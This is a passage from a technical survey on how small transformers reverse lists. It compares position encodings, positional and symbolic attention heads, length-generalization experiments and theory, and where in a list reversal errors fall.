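- Position 8 writes C and needs offset 7. It can also see offset 5, which leads to A. So offset 7 must score higher than offset 5.

Han and colleagues give this proof for a longer sequence. In the decoder format, the contradiction appears with only three items. In the same-length format it takes four items, where place 1 must attend one position to its right, place 2 must attend one position to its left, and both offsets are available from both places.

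The head can still get a few outputs right, because the large offsets that later writing positions need are out of reach at early ones. Two outputs can both be correct only if the later one's offset is out of reach at the earlier one, so the number of items left to write must at least halve from one correct output to the next. The best possible head of this kind therefore gets 3 of 5 items right, and 7 of 100.

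The proof covers only the part of the score that depends on position, so it doesn't rule out the stepping circuit, which matches letters. The first head in that circuit uses a fixed offset of one, which suits a relative encoding well.

ALiBi is more restricted than a T5-style bias. Its score always falls with distance, so based on position alone, a head attends most to its own position. Singh and colleagues found that a single ALiBi head copied from one place back with about 97% accuracy, presumably because the token part of the score shifted attention away from the head's own position. Accuracy fell to 11 to 13% at two places back. The T5-style bias could select both offsets.

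*Position Coupling* gives mirrored positions the same number, so a relative encoding only has to express a difference of 0. The person who assigns the numbers must work out the mirrored positions beforehand.

### Rotary encodings

With rotary encodings, or RoPE, each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, adding nothing to the residual stream. Rotating a query at position p by θp and a key at position j by θj makes their score depend on position only through j − p, as Singh and colleagues show. The score also depends on the query and key vectors themselves, so RoPE does not rule out reversal.

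Suppose that before the rotation all keys point in the same direction, at angle 0. After it, the key at position j has angle θj. If the query at position p has angle φ before the rotation, it has angle φ + θp afterwards, and its score with the key at j is

cos(φ + θp − θj).

The peak is at the source when φ equals −θ times the offset. With θ = 0.5, the five-item list in the decoder format needs these angles:

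| Writing position | Source | Angle of the source's key | Angle RoPE adds to the query | Angle the query needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

At each step, RoPE turns the query forward by θ = 0.5 while the source's key lies 0.5 further back, so the query itself has to turn back by 2θ = 1.0 to match. A copying head can use one fixed query direction because it needs the same angle at every step, but a reversing head needs a query that already encodes the offset, which the first layer's input doesn't contain. In the same-length format, the offset is n − 1 − 2i, so earlier layers have to supply both n and i. In the decoder format, the number of items already written is enough.

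Once the query has this information, one rotary head can do the lookup. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) trained a single head with one rotation angle on a task where the last token is a number and the network must return the symbol at that position. The keys lined up in one direction and the queries spread out by angle, each pointing at the requested position. This is the arrangement in the table, except that in their task the prompt supplies the number, so the network doesn't have to compute it.

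The rotation angle θ has to suit the length of the sequence. If θ is larger than 2π divided by the number of positions, the keys go around the circle more than once, and a query may point at two of them. If θ is too small, neighbouring keys are almost parallel. When θ was too small in this experiment, accuracy fell most for targets in the middle of the sequence and least for those near its ends.

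The follow-up paper, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), shows that in its single-angle construction, the best score exceeds the next best by at most 2π²/n² for a sequence of n positions, in the units of the cosine. That is about 0.2 for 10 positions and 0.002 for 100. A head with several angles, which this bound doesn't cover, could use fast rotations to separate neighbours and slow ones to rule out repeats, as in the sinusoidal case.

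The researchers also tested how well large language models look up a token by position and by symbol without reasoning steps. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to either count back a given number of places or find a matching letter. At 32 tokens, every model scored below 50% on counting and above 88% on matching. At 100 tokens, the scores were below 10% on counting and above 65% on matching. The researchers couldn't control the models' weights or encodings, so the results don't prove that rotation is the cause. But they suggest that a language model reversing a long list in one pass would do better by matching tokens than by counting positions.

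*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that RoPE as usually implemented behaves like a lookup a fixed distance back. This suits the previous-token head in the stepping circuit but doesn't directly help a positional reverser.

### No position encoding

Reversal without any position encoding is possible only under a causal mask, which lets each position see a different number of tokens.

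When each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the averaging that Tracr uses to compute the length can compute the position instead. With a start token in front of the list, a first-layer head that attends evenly from position p puts 1/(p + 2) of its attention on the start token, which is 1/9 at position 7 and 1/10 at position 8. The MLP can convert this fraction into a position number or any other code for the position.

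From there, a positional decoder could proceed as it would with an absolute encoding. A second-layer head copies the separator's position number, n, to the writing positions. The MLP computes the source position, and a third-layer head copies the item from it. With an absolute encoding, the same procedure takes two layers because the position numbers are available from the start.

Small experiments also indicate that a transformer needs depth to recover positional information without an encoding. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu found that a one-layer, attention-only model could not learn to copy the previous token from a four-token context without position vectors, but learned to do so approximately with them. A filmed experiment, *Real-Time Research Recording*, showed that a two-layer model could recover positional information for the same kind of task without any encoding.

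In experiments by Han and colleagues, a network without a position encoding copied the first token of a longer sequence with 16% accuracy when it had one layer and one head, and with 100% accuracy when it had two layers of four heads. Copying the previous token was harder, and accuracy averaged 53% with two layers and 74% with four. Neither task requires the network to know where a list ends, so reversal by position should need a network at least as large.

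### Experiments that compare encodings

The best-known comparison, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), trained decoders on a range of tasks, including word reversal. It drew training lengths evenly from 1 up to a limit and tested on longer sequences. Models without any position encoding did well in its overall ranking, which combines results for whole groups of tasks. As Singh and colleagues point out, the paper used sinusoidal encodings instead of learned absolute ones because learned ones have no vectors for unseen positions.

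Han and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence for reversal. They trained small decoders with five encodings (learned absolute, sinusoidal, ALiBi, rotary and none) on seven tasks that depend on position. In the reversal task, the second half of each sequence repeated the first half backwards, so the offsets were 1, 3, 5 and so on. Training sequences had 10 to 20 tokens (lists of 5 to 10 items), and test sequences had 30 to 80. With only 12 different symbols, about 0.4% of random ten-item lists have no repeats, and every test list has some because it has at least 15 items, so stepping from token to token was of little use.

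With one layer and one head, no encoding reached 80% accuracy on reversal even at the trained lengths. This agrees with the arguments above that relative encodings lead to a contradiction within each list, and absolute encodings lead to one between lists of different lengths. The table shows the rotary network's accuracy on longer sequences, where guessing gives about 8%.

| Task | Trained up to 10 tokens, tested at 30 | Trained up to 20, tested at 60 | Trained up to 40, tested at 120 |
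|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from 1 place back | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Copy from 3 places back | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Copy the first half | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Reverse the first half | 16% | 14% | 12% |

Copying the first half fails for a different reason than reversal, namely that its offset grows from one length to the next.

Han and colleagues also fitted the position part of a head's score by itself, without training a network, and checked how often it picked the correct source in longer sequences. For reversal, the fitted rotary and sinusoidal scores were right at most 3% of the time, however many frequencies were used. A head with sinusoidal encodings can still express reversal through a reflection, but each reflection works for only one length, and their fit had to transfer to other lengths. Their impossibility argument doesn't rule out the reflection, because it covers only scores that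 depend on the offset.

With two or four layers of four heads, several networks copied from one or two places back, or copied the first token, in cases where the position part of a single head could not. The extra layers did not do the same for reversal with any of the five encodings. The theory doesn't explain this failure, since it covers only a single head, and a two-layer network can reverse lists of mixed lengths. All the networks had a width of 64 and trained for only 2,000 steps, so some may not have had enough training to learn the length and the lookup together.

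Rankings of position encodings on similar tasks are a poor guide to reversal. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer decoders to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on new delays. They kept the sequence length fixed, so the distances were new but the positions were not. All the networks did well on the trained delays, but on the new ones, networks without a position encoding did best and rotary networks did worst. This ranking may not hold for reversal because copying uses the same offset for every token, unlike reversal.

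In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained networks of three sizes with nine encodings each and found that different tasks needed different encodings to work on longer inputs. They didn't test reversal, but their result means that a ranking of encodings from one task may not hold for another.

### Measuring whether a head attends by position

An attention map of one list can't always distinguish a head that attends to position 2 from one that attends to the letter K. A 2025 paper by Urrutia and colleagues defines the difference for any head by keeping the query fixed and rearranging the tokens before it. The head acts positionally on that input if each position keeps its score whichever token is there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

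Few trained heads are perfectly positional or perfectly symbolic, so the researchers measure how closely each head matches either behavior. They divide the input into blocks, average the attention weight within each block, swap two blocks and average again. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the averages at those two block positions before and after the swap. The symbolic score compares the averages after the swap with the earlier ones in exchanged order, because a symbolic head's attention should move with the tokens.

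Suppose each block is one token, and the decoder has written P and A and is at position 7. If we swap K and A in the list to get G, C, A, K, P but leave the written answer unchanged, an ideal stepping head splits its attention between the A in the list and the A just written.

| Head | Weights on positions 2 and 3 before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the mirrored position | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
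| Steps back by matching the token | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Averages evenly | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

The last row illustrates the exclusion principle of Urrutia and colleagues, who prove that a head can be close to both kinds of behaviour only if its attention scores are nearly constant. The length-finding head in the RASP program for reversal would therefore rate high on both, while a head that reads the length from the last position would rate high only on positional behaviour.

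They applied the measure to several families of language models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on prompts that listed 256 names with their favourite colours, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. They also scored each rotation frequency separately. Fairly fast rotations were associated with positional behaviour and slow ones with symbolic behaviour, while the very fastest often scored high on both.

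The 2026 follow-up tracked the scores during training in twelve-layer networks with one head per layer. Both scores were high at first because the untrained heads attended almost evenly. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. Tracking the scores in a small reverser would show whether its copying head first matches tokens and later switches to positions, or the other way round.

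For reversal, the measure separates the stepping account from the two positional ones, but not those two from each other, because a scalar pointer and a length table both ignore the letters. It also has to be applied to the right head. The previous-token head in a stepping network is itself positional, so a high positional score somewhere in the network does not show which account is correct. If a researcher swaps letters in the prompt, earlier layers may change a later head's query along with its keys, which makes the result harder to interpret. Swapping the key vectors at the head itself avoids this.

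In the one-head experiments from 2025, a head restricted to slow rotations failed to look up a symbol by position but could still look one up by matching. This suggests a further test for rotary networks. Removing the fast rotations from only the copying head should break a network that reverses by position but leave one that steps from token to token mostly intact.

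## What lists of untrained length show about the learned rule

Testing a network on lists of untrained length can distinguish between rules that give identical answers on trained lengths. A network that has stored a separate lookup for each trained length has no lookup for other lengths, but the rules of computing the mirrored position and of stepping from token to token work for any length.

| Learned rule | Shorter lists than in training | Longer lists than in training |
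|---|---|---|
| Scalar pointer | Correct, if the length signal is still accurate | Correct, if the network also has usable codes for the new positions |
| Stepping from token to token | Correct if no item repeats | Correct if no item repeats and the previous-token head works at the new positions |
| Length table | Wrong | Wrong |

Lists shorter than those in training test the learned rule more fairly than longer lists do. A longer list contains positions that may never have occurred in training, so a network can fail on it because its codes for those positions are untrained, even if its rule is correct. A ten-item list uses only positions 0 to 9, which occur in every list of 31 to 40 items. If a network trained on those lengths fails on ten items, untrained position codes cannot be the reason.

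### Training on a narrow range of lengths

Zavoral and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their encoder-decoders had one layer in each stack, one attention head and a width of 128. Each task had 28,000 training pairs, made from random strings over a two-letter alphabet that were either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters long. The test sets had 2,000 pairs for every range of ten lengths. With only two letters, stepping from token to token is useless, so the experiment tests only the two positional accounts. For comparison, other networks learned to copy the string or to swap the two letters throughout.

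Exact-match accuracy shows that an answer is wrong but not how. Zavoral and colleagues added indicators for answers that are too short, are too long, or differ from the correct answer at a position both contain. They recorded these every 20 epochs, for up to 400 epochs.

Reversal was perfect or nearly so within the trained lengths. Errors rose immediately past the longest trained length and soon affected almost every list. The copying networks also failed on longer lists, but they stopped too early and what they had written was mostly correct, whereas the reversing networks made errors even in the part they wrote.

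Copying and reversal differed more on shorter lists. Networks trained only on copying usually learned to handle them, mostly after their accuracy on the trained lengths had levelled off. Reversal never extended to shorter lists. Its error was lowest at the trained lengths and higher for both shorter and longer lists, and this gap only grew during training.

The prefix indicator, though, counts one wrong letter among 40 the same as 40 random ones, so a network that always attended one place too far left would score as badly as one that attended at random. Zavoral and colleagues acknowledge that comparing prefixes may be too crude for reversal and suggest a score based on matching fragments.

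Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, had found a similar pattern on shorter strings. Their networks also had one layer in each stack, but eight heads. They trained them for 100 epochs on 28,000 binary strings of 11 to 15 items. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct.

| Task | 0–10 items | 11–15 items (trained) | 16–20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
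| Copy all but the last item | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

The dataset contained no duplicates, and only 511 binary strings have eight items or fewer, so at least 489 of the 1,000 short test strings had nine or ten. Reversal failed on all of these, although they were only one or two items shorter than the shortest training strings.

However, a score of zero doesn't prove that the network fetched the wrong items. The score for copying all but the last item also fell to almost zero, even though that task uses the same sources as plain copying, so some of these networks may have stopped in the wrong place. In a second experiment, on English–Czech translation, Variš and Bojar traced the loss of quality mainly to output length. Systems trained on short sentences produced translations that were too short, and some translations from systems trained on long sentences were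 up to ten times too long.

Zavoral and colleagues tested whether the end token caused the early stopping. They trained some networks to pad every answer to 70 tokens with visible padding. Networks specialised in one task behaved much as before, and reversal still failed on longer lists. Since every output position up to 69 occurred in this training, untrained output position codes cannot explain that failure.

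### Why copying carries over and reversal does not

When a list of n items is reversed, output step t takes its item from position n − 1 − t, so the step and the source position add to n − 1. Training on lists of 31 to 40 items therefore only pairs steps and sources whose sum is between 30 and 39. In a ten-item list the sum is 9, so the first output must come from position 9, but in training it always came from a position between 30 and 39.

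In copying, output step t always matches input position t, so a shorter list reuses step-position pairs from training. The table shows how many outputs have a correct pair that occurred in training on lists of 31 to 40 items.

| List length | Copying | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| 41 | 40 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

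These counts fit the errors well. A copying network has trained pairs for the first 40 outputs of a 50-item list, and its correct prefix ends at roughly that point, while a reversing network has no trained pairs even for the first output.

The counts show which answers the training data settles, but a network that had learned to subtract would get the untrained pairs right as well. A network whose rule holds only for sums from 30 to 39 also makes no training errors, so gradient descent would not correct it. Zavoral and colleagues similarly suspected that the attention patterns for reversal depend so heavily on length that a network cannot easily learn them from a restricted range of lengths.

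They also wondered whether their reversers were too small, since the RASP program needs two layers and theirs had one. But an encoder-decoder with one layer in each stack has more than one attention step. The encoder's self-attention runs before the decoder's lookup, so it can bring the list's length to every position, and the MLP after it can compute each item's position from the end. In the list G, C, K, A, P, counting from 0, the A at position 3 would then carry the number 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. At output step 1, the decoder only has to find the position that carries a 1.

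This explains why one layer was enough for the trained lengths. It also means the networks were deep enough for a general rule, so a lack of layers is not a good explanation for their failure on other lengths.

### What the theory predicts

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a decoder is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

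A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous position, but it cannot do other arithmetic on position numbers. Zhou and colleagues excluded other arithmetic because position codes that support it on inputs of length 20 may not do so at length 50.

RASP-L does not allow the position arithmetic needed to compute the source as 2n − 1 − p, so it rules out the scalar pointer. It does allow stepping, which needs only the previous position and a match between tokens. The RASP-L conjecture therefore implies that reversal should extend to longer lists when all items are distinct and fail when items repeat.

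Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction on forward copying. Networks trained to copy sequences of up to 40 distinct tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly, while networks trained on strings made from only two symbols failed on longer strings. In a separate task, writing out all the numbers from a to b, networks did not generalize to longer sequences at all if every training sequence had the same length. The training sets of Zavoral and colleagues also lacked variety in length, because they contained no short lists.

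The conjecture concerns a trained network's behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its weights resemble the program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of the conjecture into a theorem, which underlies the guarantee in *Born a Transformer*. They assume an idealised form of training that, for each maximum length N, selects a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length N/2 and has a near-minimal penalty on size, precision and weights. If one algorithm of a restricted kind solves the task at every length, the selected transformer is correct up to length N once N is large enough, though the theorem doesn't specify how large.

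Under this restriction, apart from repeating patterns such as odd and even, the positional part of an attention score may depend only on the offset between the two positions, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. It must also be zero beyond some fixed distance.

Looking up the mirrored position breaks this rule because the offset changes at every output step and grows without limit as lists get longer. Stepping satisfies the rule, so the theorem covers reversing lists of distinct items but not lists with repeats.

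Huang and colleagues also checked whether trained networks satisfy the assumption about offsets. They took five small networks that handled longer inputs well, on tasks such as sorting and copying distinct tokens. For each head, they computed the positional part of the score for every pair of positions and measured its variance among pairs with the same offset. Most heads showed almost no variation. The one clear exception was a first-layer head in the copying network, with a variance of about 8. That head still put about 80% of its attention on the previous position, wherever in the context the researchers placed a 50-token window.

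None of the five networks reversed lists. All were chosen because they succeeded, so the measurements can't show whether networks that fail on longer inputs lack the property. The method would still suit a network trained to reverse lists. The first head of a stepping network should pass, but the copying head of a network that computes the mirrored position should fail, because its attention depends on the sum of the two positions and on the length of the list.

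A network that reverses a list by stepping backward can still fail at untrained lengths. Huang and colleagues constructed an induction circuit with two first-layer heads, one that attends to the previous token at low positions and another that does so at high positions. The network is correct on inputs up to half its maximum length, wherever they start, but makes mistakes on the longest ones. A network that steps backward could likewise rely on different heads at different positions.

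### Tests on reversal from 2025 and 2026

*Born a Transformer* provides the most direct test, in which small decoders matched the theory up to length 150. With absolute encodings, the networks for lists of distinct items had two layers and a width of 64. The networks for lists with repeats were larger, with four layers and a width of 256, but still failed on longer inputs. The researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training so that every position vector was trained.

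The researchers searched 54 combinations of layers, heads, width and learning rate. Among those with perfect accuracy up to length 50, they kept the one that did best on lengths 51 to 100, so lengths 101 to 150 are the independent test. They needed the search because networks that were perfect on the trained lengths could perform differently on longer ones. The result shows that a small decoder can learn a general rule for distinct items, but not that every successful training run finds one.

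In 2026, Huang and colleagues extracted a stepping program from networks that had passed a similar test. They argue that their results strengthen the evidence linking short RASP programs to success on longer inputs. For reversal, their work connects the behaviour the theory predicts with the mechanism it assumes.

For lists with repeats, the failure that Han and colleagues found with all five of their encodings is what the theory predicts.

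An apparent counterexample is *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), which first trained a network on 2 million strings of 1 to 10 digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 strings one digit longer than before, then trained for 500 steps on all the data so far, including its own answers. After about 100 rounds, it was perfect at both copying and reversing strings of more than 120 digits. Any string of more than ten digits must repeat a digit, so a rule that matches only the current digit would not have been enough.

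This is still consistent with the theory, because the training range kept growing and the network could change along with it. A strict length table fits less well because it would have no entries at length 11. The network would have produced arbitrary answers there and then trained on them.

A possible explanation is that lengthening a list by one item requires little that is new. In the decoder format, the offset at output step t is 2t + 1 whatever the length. If a network trained on lists of up to ten items has learned offsets instead of pairs of absolute positions, it needs one new offset for an eleven-item list and thirty for a forty-item list. This would reconcile the result with the failures that Han and colleagues found, since their shortest test lists were five items longer than any in training.

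### Untrained position codes or a length table

Position codes that never appeared in training cause some failures on longer lists, but they can't explain every failure. Zhou and colleagues shifted their training examples along the context so that all position vectors received training, and copying with repeats still failed. In *Born a Transformer*, reversal with repeats failed under the same conditions. The reversal models of Zavoral and colleagues also failed on lists shorter than the training lists, even though every position had appeared in training.

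In a small 2024 experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted 200 position vectors, together with query and key matrices, to reproduce a chosen pattern of scores. They trained on windows of 50 positions that started at random places, so every vector received training, and tested on windows of up to 150. With wide vectors, a pattern that picked out the position a fixed number of places back carried over to the longer windows. Patterns that picked out every position beyond a certain distance, or every position at a prime distance, carried over poorly. Although every vector had been trained, pairs of positions more than 50 apart had never occurred together in training.

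For the narrow-range reversers, then, untrained pairs of positions are a better explanation than untrained codes. But this doesn't establish that they use a length table, because a network might compute the length and subtract, using an MLP that is accurate only for lengths from 31 to 40. If it computed a length of twelve for a ten-item list, it would attend two places too far right for every source. Its answer would contain most of the reversed list, shifted by two places. A table with no entry for ten items would not be expected to produce this shift. Exact-match scores and the prefix indicator would mark both answers as wrong.

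A cleaner test would be to train a model on lists of 1 to 40 items, leaving out those of exactly 20, and then test it on the missing length. Every position code would be trained and the length would lie well inside the training range, but no pair of step and source position with a sum of 19 would ever have occurred as a correct answer. A scalar pointer should handle lists of 20 almost as well as lists of 19 or 21, while a table would have no entries for them. All the experiments described here trained on an unbroken range of lengths, so they can't distinguish the two.

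## Errors at the ends of the list and what causes them

Transformers trained to reverse lists also make mistakes at lengths within their training range. At these lengths, Variš and Bojar's networks got about one list in six wrong, and reversal was the only one of their string tasks with any errors. The ends of the list are a plausible place for such mistakes. The outermost items stand next to a start or end token, or next to nothing, and a model that misjudges the length attends to a position outside the list for its first or last output.

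### What each cause does to the five-item list

The correct output for G, C, K, A, P is P, A, K, C, G. The table shows what the network would write if one thing went wrong. The last column lists which of Zavoral and colleagues' error indicators each output would trigger.

| Cause | Output | Wrong places | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length read as 6, end token after the list | end, P, A, K, C | all | differs |
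| Length read as 4, start token before the list | A, K, C, G, start | all | differs |
| Attention at place 1 leaks to a neighbour | P, K, K, C, G | 1 | differs |
| Decoder stops too early | P, A, K | 3 and 4 missing | short |
| Decoder stops too late | P, A, K, C, G, G | one extra | long |
| Stepping decoder skips an item | P, K, C, G | 1 onwards | short, differs |

A misread length shifts the whole answer by one place, which the indicators can't distinguish from a single blurred item.

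If there are no special tokens around the list, a scalar pointer that points past the end selects the nearest item instead. A length misread as 6 then gives P, P, A, K, C, and a length misread as 4 gives A, K, C, G, G. In both cases the only correct output is at an end, so a misread length is a poor explanation for errors that occur only at the ends. In the decoder format, an error of one in n can move the source by two places, which puts the sources for two outputs outside the list. A misread length can also look like a stopping error, because a decoder that copies an end token at its first step gives an empty answer.

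A same-length network can't make real stopping errors, because its output is always as long as its input. When the copying networks of Zavoral and colleagues, which could make them, continued past the correct end, they usually repeated the last correct token a few times, as in the fifth row.

The last row applies only to a network that steps from token to token. If it writes K instead of A after P, its next step starts from K, and it continues correctly to C and G. The error drops A and moves every later token one place earlier. A positional decoder that makes the same error writes P, K, K, C, G, because the position it reads next doesn't depend on the token it just wrote.

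### Spread attention favours the ends

Lippe's one-layer network put some attention on the neighbours of each source and still got every output right. A wider spread could cause errors, but with a scalar pointer the problem is smallest at the ends.

The pointer gives position j a score of −(j − target)², so the source gets 0, its direct neighbours −1 and the items two places away −4. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.018. In the middle of the list they add up to 1 + 2 × 0.37 + 2 × 0.018 ≈ 1.77, so the source gets 1/1.77, or 56% of the attention. When the source is the first or last item, it has neighbours on one side only, so the sum is about 1.39 and the source gets 72%.

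| Output place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | P | A | K | C | G |
| Weight on the source | 72% | 57% | 56% | 57% | 72% |
| Weight on each direct neighbour | 27% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 27% |

Attention can also be more spread out at the ends than in the middle before errors become possible. Repeated letters combine their attention weights, so in the worst case, where every wrong position holds the same letter, the source position needs more than half of the attention for the model to output the right letter. With the scores above, it always has more than half. Multiplying all the scores by a factor below 1 flattens the attention. The weight on the source falls below one half at a factor of about 0.78 for the middle item and about 0.35 for the end items.

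Sharper scores remove the problem at every position. One of Mehta and colleagues' hand-written models, which evaluates Boolean expressions, multiplies its query by 200. According to its description, the leak to other positions is then about e⁻²⁷.

If a network does worse at the ends, the cause must be something other than spread, possibly the special tokens. With an end token after P, P has neighbours on both sides, and the weights for the first output become 57% on P, 21% on A and 21% on the end token. This only removes the ends' advantage. But if the head also scores the end token 1 higher than its distance warrants, perhaps because that token occurs in every list and its key has picked up some extra weight, P and the end token tie at 42% each. At output place 1, where the end token is two places from the source, the same bias lowers the source's weight only from 56% to 55%, so a small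 bias towards a special token hurts almost only the outermost output.

The other possible cause is that some positions rarely occur in training. If a network trains on equal numbers of lists of each length from 1 to 100, position 0 occurs in every list and position 99 in only one list out of a hundred. In the same-length format, both ends of a long list depend on its least trained position, which serves as the key for the first output and the query for the last. Errors from this cause should occur at both ends, fade towards the middle and be rare in short lists, whereas a biased special token should cause errors at every length. In the decoder format, the last outputs are more likely to be wrong, because the highest positions occur only at the end of the longest answers.

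If the model uses a length table, a length that is rare in training should cause about as many errors in the middle of the list as at its ends, because each training list of that length trains every entry in that length's row.

### The middle item

Reversing a list of odd length leaves the middle item in place, so in the same-length format the residual stream at that position already carries the correct output. The middle should therefore be the easiest position to predict, as long as the attention head doesn't add a stronger signal from another position.

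The Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues are an exception. Their heads score nearer matches higher, but the researchers added a bias against a position attending to itself. A match one place away has the full score of 1, and the score falls with distance from there. A match at the head's own position scores only 1/N, as if it were N places away, where N is the maximum sequence length (0.125 for N = 8).

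The discount makes no difference if the head matches on position numbers, since only one position can match. If the head matches on something that several positions share, such as a letter, it usually attends to another matching position instead of its own. The discount could also slow learning. If it applies while the choices are still soft, a correct match at the middle item starts with an eighth of the score a match at a neighboring position would get. Friedman and colleagues don't report errors by position, so this is a conjecture.

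### A list that fails in the middle

The audit by Lee and colleagues seems to contain the only published example of a failing list with the network's full output. They trained 240 reversal programs, five for each of 48 architectures, on lists of one to six values drawn from five symbols, with a start token before each list and an end token after it. The best program, which had four layers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, got 99.96% of tokens and 99.79% of whole lists right on a sampled test set.

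Lee and colleagues then looked for failures that sampling might miss. They translated the program into logical constraints and had a solver search, one length at a time, for a list that the program failed to reverse exactly. They counted a failure only if running the extracted Python code confirmed it. They found the first failure at a total length of 5, which is three values plus the two boundary tokens, and another at a total length of 6.

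The printed three-value example is 3, 1, 3. Its reverse is also 3, 1, 3, but the program returns 3, 3, 3. The error is at position 1 (counting from 0), the middle of the list, where the correct item stays in place.

A misread length would not produce this answer. If the program read the length as 4, it would write an end token, 3, 1. If the head stopped at the last item, it would write 3, 3, 1 instead. If the program read the length as 2, it would write 1, 3 and then a start token or another 3. We can learn little about the ends from this list because it is a palindrome. A program that took its first output from position 0 instead of position 2 would still write 3. Both neighbours of the middle item are also 3s, so we can't tell which one the program copied, or whether it copied either.

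The two accuracies give a rough idea of how many tokens are wrong in a failing list. There are 19,530 possible lists of one to six values, and most of them have six. If they are all equally likely, the average length is 5.75, and

wrong tokens per failing list = (0.04% × 5.75) / 0.21% ≈ 1.1.

Because of rounding, the true share of wrong tokens could be from 0.035% to 0.045%, and the share of failing lists from 0.205% to 0.215%. Even if every test list had six values, a failing list would have at most 1.3 wrong tokens on average. Each failing list has at least one wrong token, so the test lists must have averaged at least 4.6 values, not the 3.5 that equal numbers of each length would give.

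Failing lists average about one wrong token each, which fits a local error much better than a misread length. Misreading the length of a six-value list by one would shift every output by one place. One output would then come from a boundary token, and each of the other five would be right only by chance, one time in five, giving five wrong tokens on average. If the remaining failures had one wrong token each, misread lengths could account for at most about 8% of failing lists. This estimate may rest on very few failures, since only about four lists failed if the test set had the 2,000 lists that Friedman and colleagues used.

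The failure rate also shows that the errors depend on the values. If the program always fetched the wrong item at one place in four-value lists, about 500 of the 625 such lists would fail. That is 2.6% of all lists, twelve times the observed rate. The same mistake in six-value lists would make about 12,500 lists fail. Even in three-value lists, it would cause too many failures, about 0.5% of all lists. So the program probably fetches from the right position for nearly every combination of length and place, and fails only when certain values occur together.

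The last step of a Transformer Program could produce such errors. It adds up what all the program's variables contribute to each possible answer and picks the highest total, so a program can retrieve the correct item and still output a different one. Lee and colleagues traced a case like this in a program that ranks values by frequency. Before one count was added, the correct answer led by 15.9 to 15.8. The count was right, but its learned weights favoured the other answer, which won by 14.4 to 7.3. They didn't trace the reversal failure, so it isn't known whether the 1 in 3, 1, 3 lost in the same way.

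Their sorting program, by contrast, did fail at the start of the list. Given six 3s, it returned a 1 followed by five 3s. A learned rule of thumb that favours small values early in the output could explain this, but such a rule would be of little use in reversal.

### How little evidence there is on position

No study of reversal seems to have published its errors by output position. The idea that errors cluster at the ends is based on arguments about mechanisms like the ones above, and the one published example of an error is in the middle of the list.

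Large language models have supplied more data on reversal, but only by list length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to reverse lists, usually with 200 samples at each length. They assume that small errors in attention add up over the context, and that an answer goes wrong when the largest error at any output step crosses a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy on a list of c items has two free parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

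accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

which stays close to 1 for short lists and then drops. The formula fitted all three models well, although it was too optimistic about Flash on short lists.

The formula uses only the largest error in each answer, so it does not predict which output fails. The models also wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, so they differ greatly from a small network that reverses a list directly. One finding is still useful here. A formula that treats errors at different outputs as independent fitted the data poorly, and Raju and Netrapalli argue that errors within one answer are correlated. Ten wrong outputs in one list are therefore weaker evidence than one wrong output in each of ten lists.

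*Pure Transformer with Integrated Experts for Scene Text Recognition* (2022) studies decoders that read words in photographs. Its error counts could be a model for the missing plot of reversal errors by position. It counts the errors at each position in five-letter words where the network got exactly one letter wrong, or exactly two. One network wrote the words forward and the other wrote them backward. In both, the first letter written was wrong most often, so the order of writing mattered more than the position in the word. Later letters had lower error rates when the earlier ones were correct.

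This result may not hold for lists of random symbols, where earlier outputs give no hint about the next item. It might hold for a network that steps from token to token, which has to produce its first output from the separator. The same experimental design could be used directly. In reversal, the first output is also the item closest to the separator. Training a second network to copy the list forward would separate the effect of being output first from the effect of being close to the separator, because its first output is the item furthest from the separator.

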